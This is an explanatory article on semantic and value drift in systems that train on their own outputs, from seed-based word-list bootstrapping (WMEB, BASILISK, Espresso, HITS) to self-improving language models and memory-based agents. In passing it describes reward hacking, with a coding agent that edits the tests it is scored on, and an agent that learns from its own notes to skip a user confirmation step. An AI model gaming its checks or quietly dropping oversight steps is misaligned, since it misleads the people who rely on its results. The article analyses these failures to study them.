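# Value and concept drift in AI systems that learn continually from their own outputs

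## Learning from one's own outputs and how concepts drift

In self-training, or bootstrapping, a machine learning system labels new data and then trains on those labels. People provide a small amount of labeled data at the start, often just a few examples (the seeds), and the system labels the rest. The method's characteristic fault is semantic drift, in which the system's errors feed back into its training and gradually change what a learned category, word or criterion covers.

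Research on this kind of drift began with programs that built up word lists from raw text. The best-documented case is NELL, a program that began teaching itself to read in 2010. Today language models train on their own answers, and agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, learn from records of their own past work. The concepts that could drift in these newer systems include harm, honesty and the user's interest.

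### The self-training loop

The loop consists of labelling data, selecting some of the labels, retraining the model on them, and repeating. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) provides a simple example. It compares ways of sorting tweets by whether they frame a problem or a solution. In one method, a classifier labels tweets that no person has labelled, and the researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on the labels in which it has the highest confidence. The new classifier can then label tweets for another round.

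The second step often filters items by the system's own confidence. A confidence score measures how strongly an item fits the classifier's current version of the category. If the boundary of that category is already slightly wrong, items just inside it can still score high.

Training a model on its own outputs is attractive because it needs few human labels. In *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT*, Wei, Li and colleagues call manually annotated data expensive and, in the long run, unsustainable. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add that once a model matches its human supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. They define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and in which each round builds on and amplifies the results of the round before. Such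 a loop also amplifies mistakes from earlier rounds.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a training loop whose only human input is a set of topic descriptors. The language model writes questions on those topics, answers them, filters the question-answer pairs and trains on the ones that remain. Its teacher during training is a slowly updated average of its own past versions. The teacher has access to the generated answer, but the student model does not.

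It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the loop itself. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) further trained OLMo-2 language models on their own generated text over several rounds. Repetition alone did not improve text prediction or performance on other tasks at any model size. The paper attributes the successes reported elsewhere to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. For image models, *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* found that adjusting a small part of the model on labelled examples alone often beat traditional methods that also used unlabelled ones, although the model's own labels still carried a useful signal.

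Human input tends to survive somewhere in the process, and where it survives matters a good deal for drift. An anchor is a reference that the learning loop cannot change, which people use to constrain training or measure drift. Seeds act as an anchor if the system checks every round against them. If it uses them only to get started, they soon become a few entries among many. A held-out evaluation, which tests the system on items never used for training or selection, is another kind of anchor. It can reveal drift but does not steer the loop.

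### Iris and Rose

The standard illustration of semantic drift is a list of women's first names. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) describes the kind of program that would build such a list. A person gives the program a few seed names, and it searches a large body of text for patterns in which those names appear, such as "her sister X". It uses the best patterns to find new names, adds the highest-scoring ones to the list, and looks for more patterns that fit the longer list.

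Eventually the program adds "Iris" and "Rose", correctly, since both are women's names. But both words also appear in contexts like "a bouquet of X" and "X petals", which the program can now treat as patterns for its category. These patterns bring in "tulip" and "orchid", which support more gardening patterns, which bring in more flowers. The program may score "tulip" as an excellent candidate because it fits the current patterns as well as "Margaret" does, although a person reading the list would see at once that it doesn't belong.

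Drift can start with an ambiguous word or with a pattern that constrains the category too weakly, such as "I saw X", which fits a name, a flower or a bus. Some programs that expand a word list from their own outputs use only the current round's top-ranked patterns to extract new terms. McIntosh and Curran point out that as the list grows, general patterns can enter that top group, and the precise patterns from the early rounds then lose their influence.

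The timing of an error matters because every accepted term helps to choose the next ones. McIntosh and Curran's experiments started each category with five seeds and added five terms per round for 200 rounds. A wrong term from the first round makes up a tenth of the list at that point and can affect the choice of patterns in all 199 remaining rounds, while one from the last round is one entry in about a thousand and has no later rounds to affect. Not every early error spreads. A rare misspelling, for example, shares few contexts with other words and so brings in few new terms. "Iris" and "Rose" do harm because they appear in two large families of contexts.

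The damage from an early error can also take a long time to appear. The first flowers are a small minority in a list of names, and the category drifts toward flowers only after they have brought in enough others. McIntosh and Curran found that drift dominated the later rounds even after they improved the starting conditions.

### Concept drift, forgetting and reward hacking

Concept drift, in the statistical sense, is one of three phenomena that are easy to confuse with semantic drift. It is a change in the world's data that makes an unchanged model wrong. For example, after a minister leaves office, a model trained last year still gives the old name. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to test whether a model could update facts that had changed between copies without damaging its knowledge of a separate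 set that had stayed the same throughout. More learning corrects concept drift, but semantic drift can occur even when the world hasn't changed, and more of the learning that caused it makes it worse.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability because later training overwrites it. It can happen whether or not the system generated the training data. The same study trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on tool use, then on financial questions, then on biology. With GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, performance on the financial questions rose by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage.

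The study measures forgetting by taking the accuracy on each earlier task after the final stage, R(K,k), subtracting the accuracy right after that task's own stage, R(k,k), and averaging the differences. A negative average means forgetting. This measure works because the correct answers to the test questions stay fixed. If a drifting system computes its own score, the standard drifts along with what it measures, so the score can stay high.

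One method in the comparison, SDFT, avoided the loss, with all three scores finishing at or above their starting levels. It does so by pulling each new version of the model towards the outputs of the previous version, which guards against sudden change. But the previous version is itself a product of the loop, not a fixed reference point, so small shifts at each stage could still add up.

Reward hacking means pursuing a high score in ways the designers did not intend, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests edits the tests. It can happen under a fixed scoring rule because the rule does not fully capture its purpose, whereas in semantic drift the criterion itself changes. Both can occur together when a model grades its own work, because answers that exploit a lax grader become training data for the next version of that grader.

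### Concepts that guide conduct

A normative concept concerns what a system should do, such as harm, fairness, honesty, or the interest of the person it is helping. Value drift is semantic drift in such a concept, or a weakening of its influence on the system's behaviour. A 2023 research agenda named drift in self-training as a problem.

Unlike a word list, a language model's concept of harm has no entries to read, and it can exist without a written definition. Researchers can infer it from which requests the model refuses, which of two answers it scores higher when it acts as a judge (a model that scores outputs, for training or for evaluation), and what it chooses when finishing a task conflicts with taking care. A model might explain the lethal dose of a painkiller in an answer about safe storage and refuse the same figure to someone who has just described a grudge. How it treats thousands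 of such cases shows what the concept covers. Researchers can also examine the model's internals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies truthfulness and refusal as features of a model's internal mechanism, which the later stages of training can alter.

A model has to apply the rules its developers write, and how it applies a rule can change even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model sorts its own conversations into harmless and harmful, then trains on the ones it labeled harmless. If it wrongly labels a borderline conversation harmless, training on that conversation can make it slightly more likely to accept similar ones in the next round.

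Drift in a normative concept is harder to measure than drift in a list of names. In McIntosh and Curran's study, two domain experts judged whether each extracted biomedical term belonged to its category. After discussing their differences, they agreed almost perfectly on the samples they compared. People judging whether an answer was manipulative, or whether it served the user, have no reference work to settle disagreements. Some changes in a normative concept may also be improvements, whereas adding flowers to a list of women's names rarely improves it.

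### Systems that learn continually today

Current systems learn either by updating their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, or by writing to an external store that the model reads before it acts. In the second case, the weights stay frozen.

STaR and ReST-EM are early weight-updating methods for language models. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes them as having a model generate solutions to problems, filter them and learn from those that pass. Later methods do not use known correct answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), TTRL and R-Zero use a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model earns reward for agreeing with it. When most of the answers share an error, the model earns reward for repeating that error.

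In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes answers, judges them, and then trains on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many such methods still start from human-supervised training or rely on human-written prompts and judging formats. It groups these methods by the evidence that continues to anchor the judge.

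In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) report a system that carries out the later training of a model with 30 billion weights, with no human in the loop. People normally spend weeks on this work, proposing changes to data and methods, reading the test results and deciding what to keep.

Most published experiments cover few rounds. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists two rounds for the method Sherlock, three for Agent0-VL and nine for ISR-DPO. Each of these rounds contains many small updates, so the counts are not directly comparable to the 200 rounds of the word-list experiments. Still, a slow shift has little time to appear in a short run. *Learning What to Practice* mentions that SRT, a majority-vote method, improved at first but collapsed when training went on for longer.

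Agents with frozen weights learn through what they write down. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives the examples of Reflexion and ExpeL, which store reflections on past attempts, and Voyager, which stores skills. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent carries out an episode, observes the feedback, updates the stored material and uses it next time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a record as self-evolution only if it shapes later behaviour.

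An agent that learns from its own notes is in the same loop as a self-training model, except that its outputs change its prompt instead of its weights. Suppose an agent notes that a user does not mind if it skips a confirmation step. In later sessions it reads the note and skips the step, the user fails to notice, and the agent records another success as evidence for the note, even though the note led it to skip the step. One method in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* activates a rule only after several episodes have corroborated it, which is a stricter version of the select step.

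Poor selection can measurably reduce performance here too. *Hippo* (2026) found that an agent that kept adding experience from both failures and successes, without ever consolidating it, could lose its early gains and end up performing worse than with no memory at all. That result concerns task success, which can decline this way without any shift in a concept.

Someone who suspects a bad note can read it and delete it, but a change in the weights has no single entry to delete. The usual remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the model, which loses whatever else it has learned since. Newer designs combine stored notes with weight changes. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes TMEM, in which an agent that fills its context window turns the session into questions and answers and trains a small set of added weights on them. The lessons of the session then keep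 affecting the agent's behaviour after the text has left its prompt.

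## Word lists grown from a few seed terms

A program that grows a word list stores what it learns as readable words, so researchers can count its errors at each stage. Most such programs follow a design called mutual bootstrapping, which Riloff and Jones (1999) introduced in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* to collect names of places, companies, job titles and weapons from ordinary text.

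### Mutual bootstrapping

Before the loop starts, a separate program goes through the unlabelled text and generates a pattern for every noun phrase, such as "headquartered in X", and records all the phrases that fit each pattern. For 1,500 news articles about terrorism, this produced 14,064 candidate patterns. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. Score every pattern against the current list, which at first holds only the seeds.
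2. Choose the highest-scoring pattern that is not already in use.
3. Add every phrase that fits this pattern to the list.
4. Return to step 1 with the longer list.

Of the N different phrases that fit a pattern, F are ones the program already counts as members of the category. The pattern's score is R × log2(F), where R is F/N. R is higher for more reliable patterns, and log2(F) is higher for patterns that find more members, so a pattern can score well even if many of its phrases are wrong. Riloff and Jones intended this, because a pattern like "kidnapped in X" picks up dates as well as places, but without it the program would miss many places.

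Their list of locations shows how errors enter. The program began with ten seeds, including "city", "region" and "guatemala", and in the fifth round it chose the pattern "shot in X". Of the twelve phrases that fitted the pattern, five counted as known locations, which gives a score of 5/12 × log2(5), or about 0.97. One of the five was "soyapango", a city in El Salvador that the program had added two rounds earlier. This correct entry helped the pattern get chosen, since the score would have been about 0.67 without it. The pattern then added "head", "back" and "left side" to the list, because the articles often reported where on the body a bullet had struck.

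In a simplified version of this loop, the seeds provably lose their influence eventually. To limit the damage from bad entries, Riloff and Jones added an outer loop. After each run of the inner loop, the program kept the five new phrases extracted by the most patterns, discarded everything else from that run, and started again from the seeds and all the phrases it had kept so far.

Precision, the share of entries that belong to the category, still fell. For company names taken from web pages, it was 80% after 20 passes of the outer loop and 46% after 50. These percentages cover every entry added up to that point, so the accurate early entries raise the later figure. In the last ten passes alone, 9 of 43 company names and 6 of 50 job titles were correct. Precision for locations in the news articles hardly declined, with 32 of 50 correct in the first ten passes and 31 of 50 in the last ten.

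When Riloff and Jones used the same loop to build a list of vehicles from the terrorism articles, the result looked very much like the list of weapons, because the vehicles in those articles were often car bombs or fighter planes. They thought treating vehicles as weapons usually made sense for such texts, but someone who wanted a general list of vehicles would count it as drift.

### Competing categories

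In the 1999 method, a single misleading pattern could add many words that didn't belong to the category, because the inner loop accepted everything that fitted the pattern. *A Bootstrapping Method for Learning Semantic Lexicons using Extraction Pattern Contexts* (Thelen and Riloff, 2002) presented BASILISK, a program that scores each candidate word on all the patterns it fits. For each of these patterns, BASILISK counts the known category members that also fit, adds one and takes the logarithm. The word's score is the average of these logarithms.

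The logarithm limits the influence of any one pattern. Suppose one word fits ten patterns, nine of which match no known members while the tenth matches 50, and another word fits ten patterns that match five members each. A plain average gives both words a score of five. With logarithms, the first word scores about 0.57 and the second about 2.58.

Thelen and Riloff's BASILISK can also grow several lists at once. A program that grows only one list cannot detect when it has started adding words from another category. BASILISK adds each word to at most one list, and its best version ranks a candidate by its score for one category minus its highest score for any other. A word with strong evidence for two categories therefore ranks low in both.

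On 1,700 terrorism articles, 829 of the first 1,000 words that this version listed as people were correct, compared with 278 for Thelen and Riloff's own implementation of the 1999 method. That improvement reflects both the new scoring and the competition between categories. Competition alone usually made little difference until many rounds had passed and the lists had grown large enough to overlap.

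Some of the late errors in these experiments came from a shortage of correct words rather than from drift. The articles contained only 112 words for times, but the program kept adding five words per round until it had 1,000, so its precision for that category could not have ended above about 11%.

Curran, Murphy and Scholz made the boundaries between categories stricter in 2007 with mutual exclusion bootstrapping. Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* describes it as a set of parallel loops, one per category. If two categories select the same pattern in a round, the program drops that pattern permanently, which removes patterns that fit almost anything. If they select the same word, the program sets it aside for that round.

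The method assumes that every word belongs to only one category, an assumption Murphy and Curran call "clearly false". "French", for instance, is both a nationality and a language. If only one category's patterns have matched an ambiguous word so far, the program puts the word in that category, even if it usually means something else. Murphy and Curran defend the assumption by saying that it greatly reduces errors in practice.

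### Stop categories

Competition between lists stops one from drifting into another category only if the program is also growing a list for that category. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, gives the example of a list of women's names that drifts into gemstones through "Ruby" and "Pearl". A program that collects only names, cities and dates has no other list for the gemstones to go into.

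Researchers therefore added stop categories, which the program grows alongside the others and then discards. The 2007 set for web text covered addresses, body parts, chemicals, colours, drinks, food, jewels and web terms. Murphy and Curran tested their program with and without stop categories, using ten random orderings of the other categories. Average accuracy over the first 50 words was 75% with stop categories and 69% without, and results varied by about three points between orderings.

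To choose stop categories, someone has to notice that a list has drifted, identify what it drifted toward, and test seeds for a new category that will prevent that drift. According to McIntosh, a biomedical expert spent about 15 days on this for a single collection of texts.

Competition between categories also helps programs that label words in context. Huang and Riloff (2010), in *Inducing Domain-specific Semantic Class Taggers from (Almost) Nothing*, trained classifiers on posts from a veterinary message board, where "lab" usually means a dog. Throughout the training loop, every example that one classifier accepted became a counterexample for the others. This worked substantially better than training each classifier separately on its own labels. NELL later applied exclusion constraints on a much larger scale.

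### Keeping the early patterns

Mutual exclusion did not stop general patterns from displacing the precise ones that a program finds in its first rounds. *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition* (McIntosh and Curran, 2008) addressed this with WMEB, a program that keeps a pool of every pattern it has ever selected, gives them all equal weight, and adds at least one new pattern per round.

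WMEB also changed how the program breaks ties between candidates. The earlier method chose the words and patterns that would bring in the most new material, which made drift more likely. WMEB chooses those with the strongest statistical association with what it has already accepted. Over the first 500 terms in each biomedical category, precision was 58.6% with neither change, 76.4% with the pool alone, 77.8% with the new weighting alone, and 88.2% with both.

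Stop categories contributed a good deal to that result. Over the first 400 terms, they raised WMEB's precision from 77.4% to 89.4%, but BASILISK's only from 70.0% to 71.0%. WMEB's list of diseases had drifted into body parts before body parts became a stop category.

More human input at the start did not always help. When McIntosh and Curran gave WMEB 100 seeds per category instead of five, its precision over the first 200 terms dropped from 89.5% to 72.2%. With so many seeds, far more patterns matched two or more categories in the early rounds, and the program excluded all of those patterns.

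WMEB's precision for antibodies also depended on the kind of text, falling from 95% on abstracts to 30% on full-length articles. The program had learned patterns from the methods sections, where researchers name their suppliers, so it collected the names of companies that sell antibodies.

### The MEDLINE experiment

In 2009 McIntosh and Curran ran WMEB and BASILISK until each category had 1,000 terms. They used about 16 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, and divided the text into five-word sequences. The middle word was a candidate term, and the two words on each side formed the pattern.

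The ten categories were antibodies, cells, cell lines, diseases, drugs, molecular functions, mutations, proteins and genes, symptoms, and tumours. The five hand-picked seeds for diseases were asthma, hepatitis, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. Four stop categories (amino acids, animals, body parts and organisms) grew alongside the ten over the 200 rounds. The experts who judged the results were fairly lenient, accepting obvious misspellings and counting an ambiguous word as correct if it appeared under any of its proper categories.

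WMEB's precision was 90.3% for terms 1–200, 82.3% for terms 401–600, and 62.0% for terms 801–1000. The last figure is an average over categories whose precision varied widely, with only 41.5% for antibodies and 33.0% for mutations.

The choice of seeds had a large effect. McIntosh and Curran ran each program ten times with seeds drawn at random from terms that the experts had already confirmed. Over the first 100 terms, WMEB's precision ranged from 79.3% to 93.5% and BASILISK's from 58.3% to 78.8%. How well a seed set did with one program barely predicted how well it did with the other (R² = 0.13). BASILISK's lists from different seeds shared on average only 18% of their first 100 terms.

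Experts could not reliably pick the best seeds. In one set of trials, WMEB averaged 91.6% with random seeds and 88.1% with hand-picked ones. Researchers had usually compared programs on a single set of seeds, so small differences in the earlier results deserve some caution.

### Bagging

This variation suggested that drift could be reduced by bagging, which means running a method many times on different samples and combining the results by vote. A wrong term that enters the list only when the program starts from certain seeds will get few votes, but an error that most runs share will stay in the list.

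The first version drew 50 seed sets from 2,100 terms that experts had confirmed, but confirming terms takes the human labour that the method was meant to save. McIntosh and Curran then drew the seeds from WMEB's own output. They ran the program once from the hand-picked seeds, took 50 random seed sets from the first 500 terms of each resulting list, and ran it again from each set. They ranked the terms by how many of the 50 new lists contained them. Precision for terms 801–1000 rose from 62.0% to 72.1% when the sampling favoured terms near the top of the original list.

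Without the preference for early terms, when all 500 terms were equally likely to become seeds, precision for terms 801–1000 was 59.1%, slightly lower than without bagging. Even with the preference, bagging reduced BASILISK's precision from 58.3% to 49.6%. Its original lists contained more errors, so more of its new seeds were wrong.

### The drift score

Even with bagging, more than a quarter of the last 200 terms were wrong. McIntosh and Curran therefore devised a score to detect drift while the list was growing. For a candidate term t:

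drift(t, n, m) = (average similarity of t to the first n terms) / (average similarity of t to the last m terms)

Two words count as similar if they appear in similar contexts across the whole text collection. A candidate's score is its similarity to the early terms divided by its similarity to the recent ones, so a low score means that it resembles the recent terms much more. The program rejected candidates that scored below 0.2.

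Suppose a program building a list of women's names has recently added several flowers, and "tulip" is the next candidate. If its average similarity is 0.03 to the first 100 terms and 0.30 to the last five, its drift score is the ratio of the two, 0.1, and the program rejects it. The score does not depend on how well "tulip" fits the current patterns.

The table gives WMEB's precision when it starts from the same hand-picked seeds. Both uses of the drift score have n = 100 and m = 5.

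| Method | Terms 1–200 | Terms 401–600 | Terms 801–1000 | All 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMEB alone | 90.3% | 82.3% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Bagging from its own list | 92.9% | 80.7% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| Drift filter after the loop | 90.2% | 82.3% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Drift filter inside the loop | 90.5% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.8% |

Running the filter after the loop did not improve the results, although it removed many wrong terms. By then those terms had already helped to select patterns, and the patterns had brought in more terms of the same kind. Deleting entries from the finished list moved later entries up into the first 1,000, and many of these were wrong too. When the filter ran inside the loop, rejected terms never helped to select patterns, which also prevented the errors that would have followed.

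For terms 801–1000, the filter inside the loop raised precision to 87.5% for antibodies and 92.0% for mutations. The abstracts evidently still contained plenty of correct terms for both categories, so a shortage of them did not cause WMEB's poor late results there.

The seeds are the obvious reference for such a score because people chose them, but McIntosh and Curran found that using only the seeds (n = 5) was inadequate, as was any other value of n below 20. They give no figures for the seeds-only trial and do not explain why it failed. Five words probably cover too little of a category. A genuine disease name may share few contexts with asthma, hepatitis, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria.

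A reference of 100 terms covers much more, and it worked best. Later rounds could not change it, but it was only partly independent of the program, which had chosen 95 of the terms itself. With these seeds, about one in eight of WMEB's first 100 terms was wrong.

### How far the result depended on human choices

The gain was smaller with randomly chosen seeds than with hand-picked ones. Across ten random seed sets, the filter raised average precision for terms 401–600 from 66.8% to 73.1%. In McIntosh's 2010 experiments with random seeds, the filtered program's precision averaged only 61.7% for terms 801–1000.

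Precision also depended on the stop categories. With hand-picked seeds, McIntosh measured 62.1% for terms 801–1000 without stop categories and 79.8% with the original expert's four. A second expert, who knew little about this kind of program, designed another set, which gave 63.3%. Over all 1,000 terms, the second set reduced precision for tumours from 39.5% to 16.3%.

McIntosh then built stop categories automatically from the terms that the filter had rejected for drift. Once the program had saved at least 20 of these terms, it looked for a group of similar ones to use as seeds for a new stop category. One group consisted of "aortas", "eyes", "legs", "mucosa" and "retinas", much like the body-part category that the first expert had designed by hand. Another consisted of nationalities.

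These categories raised precision for terms 801–1000 from 62.1% to 72.8%, even though they formed only partway through the run. When McIntosh restarted the program with all of them in place, precision over the full 1,000 terms reached 81.4%, close to the 82.8% with the first expert's categories. With random seeds, they outperformed that expert's categories, with 70.8% precision for terms 801–1000 compared with 61.7%.

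### Tracing errors to their source

*Overcoming Semantic drift in information extraction* (2014) attributes most drift to a small number of doubtful extractions in the early rounds, which it calls drifting points. *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction* (2018), by Li, He and colleagues, gives a fuller account, based on a program that collected 90.5 million pairs such as "a dog is an animal" from web pages. The program used the pairs it had already collected to interpret ambiguous sentences. Its precision fell from over 90% in the first round to under 50% after five, while the share of errors caused by drift grew from at most 30% to more than 80%.

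Some drifting points are correct but ambiguous. Once the program has learned that a chicken is an animal, it may misread "food from animals such as pork, beef and chicken" and list pork and beef as animals. Others are mistakes. One web page listed New York among the countries a performer had toured. If the program records New York as a country, it can then add other cities to the category.

It is unclear how small the number of drifting points is. Li and colleagues labelled 20 categories by hand and marked 3,405 drifting points and 5,979 drift errors, counting plain mistakes as both. If that sample is typical, drifting points are less common than drift errors but not rare.

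If a drifting point is an incorrect pair, the program deletes it and withdraws everything it used the pair to extract. If the pair is correct but ambiguous, the program keeps it, re-examines each sentence the pair helped to interpret, and withdraws the result if another reading fits better. When a withdrawal leaves another pair with no support, the program deletes that pair too and withdraws whatever depended on it. The 2014 version removed more than 90% of the incorrect pairs, and 95% of the pairs it removed were incorrect.

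This cleaning happens after extraction has finished, as the unsuccessful drift filtering did in the MEDLINE experiment. Unlike that filter, the program has a record of which earlier entry led to each later one, so it can remove an error's consequences along with the error. Finding the drifting points still depends on knowing which categories exclude each other, because Li and colleagues used those exclusions to label training examples automatically. About a third of the one million categories received no such labels, so for these the method relied on what it had learned from related categories.

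## The word "bank" and why self-training forgets its seeds

Most programs that grow word lists keep the seeds on the list permanently, but the seeds have little effect on what the program adds in later rounds. Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008) explained this mathematically in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*, by proving that a simplified version of one such program, Espresso, produces the same final ranking of candidates whichever seeds it starts from. They then tested this prediction on sentences containing the word "bank".

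### Espresso

Pantel and Pennacchiotti (2006), in *Espresso*, presented a program that collects pairs of terms in a given relation, such as a part and its whole. It scores patterns and pairs against each other. A pattern is reliable if it occurs with many reliable pairs, and a pair is reliable if it occurs with many reliable patterns:

reliability of pattern p = average over all pairs i of (pmi(i, p) / max pmi) × reliability of i

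reliability of pair i = average over all patterns p of (pmi(i, p) / max pmi) × reliability of p

Here pmi, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a pair and a pattern occur together than they would by chance, and max pmi is its highest value in the data. Each seed has a reliability of 1. The two scores depend on each other, so the program computes them in turn. In each round it keeps the 200 best pairs and one more pattern than in the round before.

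Pantel and Pennacchiotti wanted to use generic patterns, which match many pairs, both right and wrong. For the part–whole relation, "X of Y" finds "wheel of the car" but also "house of representatives". Their algorithm, Espresso, accepts a pair from a generic pattern only if the pair also occurs often enough with reliable patterns on the web. In about six million words of news text, generic patterns increased the number of part–whole pairs from 132 to 87,203, while precision fell from 80% to about 70%. Precision fell further for the "is a" relation, from 73% to 36%.

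Espresso stops once it has five patterns, or when the average pattern score drops by more than half between rounds, so its published results come from short runs. Komachi and colleagues worked out what happens if the mutual scoring continues.

### The same ranking from any seed

The simplified Espresso algorithm has no cut-offs, so every pattern and candidate carries its score into the next round. The loop runs until the scores settle. The seeds start with a score of 1, and the program never resets their scores to 1 in later rounds.

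The data form a table, M, with a row for each pattern and a column for each candidate. Each cell records how strongly the two are associated. Multiplying the candidates' scores by M gives the patterns' scores, and multiplying those by M^T (M with its rows and columns swapped) gives the candidates' new scores. A full round therefore multiplies the candidates' scores by A = M^T M. After n rounds:

candidate scores = A^n × seed scores

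The program also rescales the scores in each round, which does not affect the ranking.

Komachi and colleagues illustrate drift with a list of tourist sites that starts from "Geneva" and "Bali", picks up patterns such as "pictures", and eventually adds "Britney Spears". A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are only three patterns:

- "hotels in X", which fits Geneva and Bali
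- "pictures of X", which fits Bali and two celebrities
- "interview with X", which fits the two celebrities

Each cell of M is 1 if the candidate fits the pattern and 0 if it does not. In A, the number linking two candidates is then the number of patterns they share. Geneva's new score is its old score plus Bali's. Bali's is twice its old score, plus Geneva's and both celebrities'. A celebrity's is twice its old score, plus twice the other celebrity's, plus Bali's. With Geneva as the only seed, and without rescaling, the scores grow as follows:

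| Rounds completed | Geneva | Bali | Each celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 39 | 38 |
| 5 | 54 | 169 | 191 |

The celebrities share no pattern with Geneva, so they score nothing in the first round. They get their first points through Bali, which shares the pattern "pictures of X" with them. They overtake Geneva in the third round and Bali in the fifth, because they share two patterns with each other and reinforce each other's scores through both in every round.

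The long-run outcome depends on the eigenvectors of A, which are sets of scores whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by A. Each multiplication scales an eigenvector by a factor called its eigenvalue, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the principal eigenvector. In this example, its proportions are 1 for Geneva, 3.79 for Bali and 4.79 for each celebrity, and it grows 4.79-fold each round. Another eigenvector, with 1 for each tourist site and −0.5 for each celebrity, doubles each round. A third shrinks to about a fifth of its size each round.

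The Geneva seed is a sum of these three eigenvectors. It contains 0.016 times the principal one, in the proportions above, and 0.4 times the one weighted towards tourist sites. Five rounds multiply the principal eigenvector by about 2,500 and the tourist-site one by only 32. By then the principal eigenvector accounts for 41 of Geneva's 54 points. Its lead more than doubles with each further round, so Geneva's proportions approach those of the principal eigenvector.

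A different seed changes how much of the principal eigenvector is present at the start, but not the eigenvector's proportions. If one of the celebrities is the seed, the scores after five rounds are 191 for Geneva, 742 for Bali and 949 for each celebrity, a ratio of about 1 : 3.9 : 5.0. If Geneva is the seed, the ratio after five rounds is 1 : 3.1 : 3.5. Both ratios are approaching 1 : 3.8 : 4.8.

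The proof requires the graph to be connected, meaning that a chain of shared patterns leads from any candidate to any other. In a connected graph, every candidate has a positive score in the principal eigenvector, so every possible seed has a component along it. If "pictures of X" did not fit Bali, a run that started from Geneva would always give the celebrities a score of zero. Mutual exclusion bootstrapping cuts links of this kind by dropping any pattern that two categories have both selected. *Graph-Theoretic Approaches to Minimally-Supervised Natural Language Learning* (Komachi, 2010) suggests that drift may not occur at all in tasks with few, unambiguous patterns, where the graph tends to be sparse.

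### Topic drift in web search

The same calculation already existed in web search. *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (Kleinberg, 1999) described a ranking method, now known as HITS, that gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Replacing the linking pages with patterns and the pages they link to with candidates gives simplified Espresso. Kleinberg proved that the authority scores converge to the principal eigenvector of a matrix built the same way as A.

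In HITS, the user's query affects only which pages enter the graph. The method takes the top 200 results of an ordinary text search and adds pages that link to them or that they link to, which usually gives between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. It then ranks them using only the links. When Kleinberg tried the query "WWW conferences", the highest-ranked pages were general resources about the web. He called this diffusion and thought it could help find a broader topic related to a narrow query.

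Bharat and Henzinger (1998), in *Improved Algorithms for Topic Distillation in a Hyperlinked Environment*, treated it as a fault and called it topic drift. Their query "jaguar and car" returned the home pages of various car manufacturers. To prevent drift, they compared the text of each page with the first 1,000 words of every page in the original search results, and removed dissimilar pages or reduced their influence. The scoring loop could not change these similarity values, so the values kept it tied to the query. Bharat and Henzinger also limited the influence of multiple links between the same two sites. In tests on 28 queries, their best version improved precision among the top ten results by at least 45% over HITS.

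### The test on "bank"

Komachi and colleagues looked for the predicted drift in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Their data included 394 passages containing "bank". People had labelled each passage with one of ten senses of the word. According to the paper, the most frequent sense was the bank of a river.

In this experiment the candidates were passages, and the patterns were the words and short word sequences around "bank". The researchers ran the loop separately for each test passage, with that passage as the only seed. They then gave the test passage the sense of "bank" that was most common among the highest-scoring training passages. They used the human labels only in this last step, not in the loop's scoring.

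After nine rounds, simplified Espresso gave every test passage the most frequent sense of "bank", whatever the seed. If the seed had kept its influence, a passage about paying in a cheque would have ended up close to other passages about financial banks. The algorithm's final ranking of the passages was identical to the HITS ranking, as the proof predicts.

The researchers also ran a filtered version, closer to the original Espresso. It kept only the 100 best passages and 20 best patterns at first, and gradually raised both limits. It settled after 20 rounds with 77.3% of the test passages correct, about ten points better than always guessing the most frequent sense. But by then it had drifted considerably toward that sense. It was right about every passage with the most frequent sense but only 30.2% of the others, compared with 94.4% and 67.4% after seven rounds.

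### Early stopping

The obvious remedy is early stopping, or ending the loop before drift sets in. The best round here was the seventh, but finding it required checking each round's output against labels of the correct senses, which self-training is meant to avoid needing. The best number of rounds also differs between tasks. Komachi and colleagues present their early-stopping results as an upper bound on what the filtered version could achieve.

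The loop's own scores cannot replace those labels. In simplified Espresso, the scores become stable only when the ranking no longer depends on the seed, so a rule that waits for stable scores stops only after the drift is complete. Espresso's original stopping rule needs no labels, but Komachi found that it did not transfer easily to word senses. A small labelled sample could be used to choose the round at which to stop, but a fair measurement of the result would then need a second sample.

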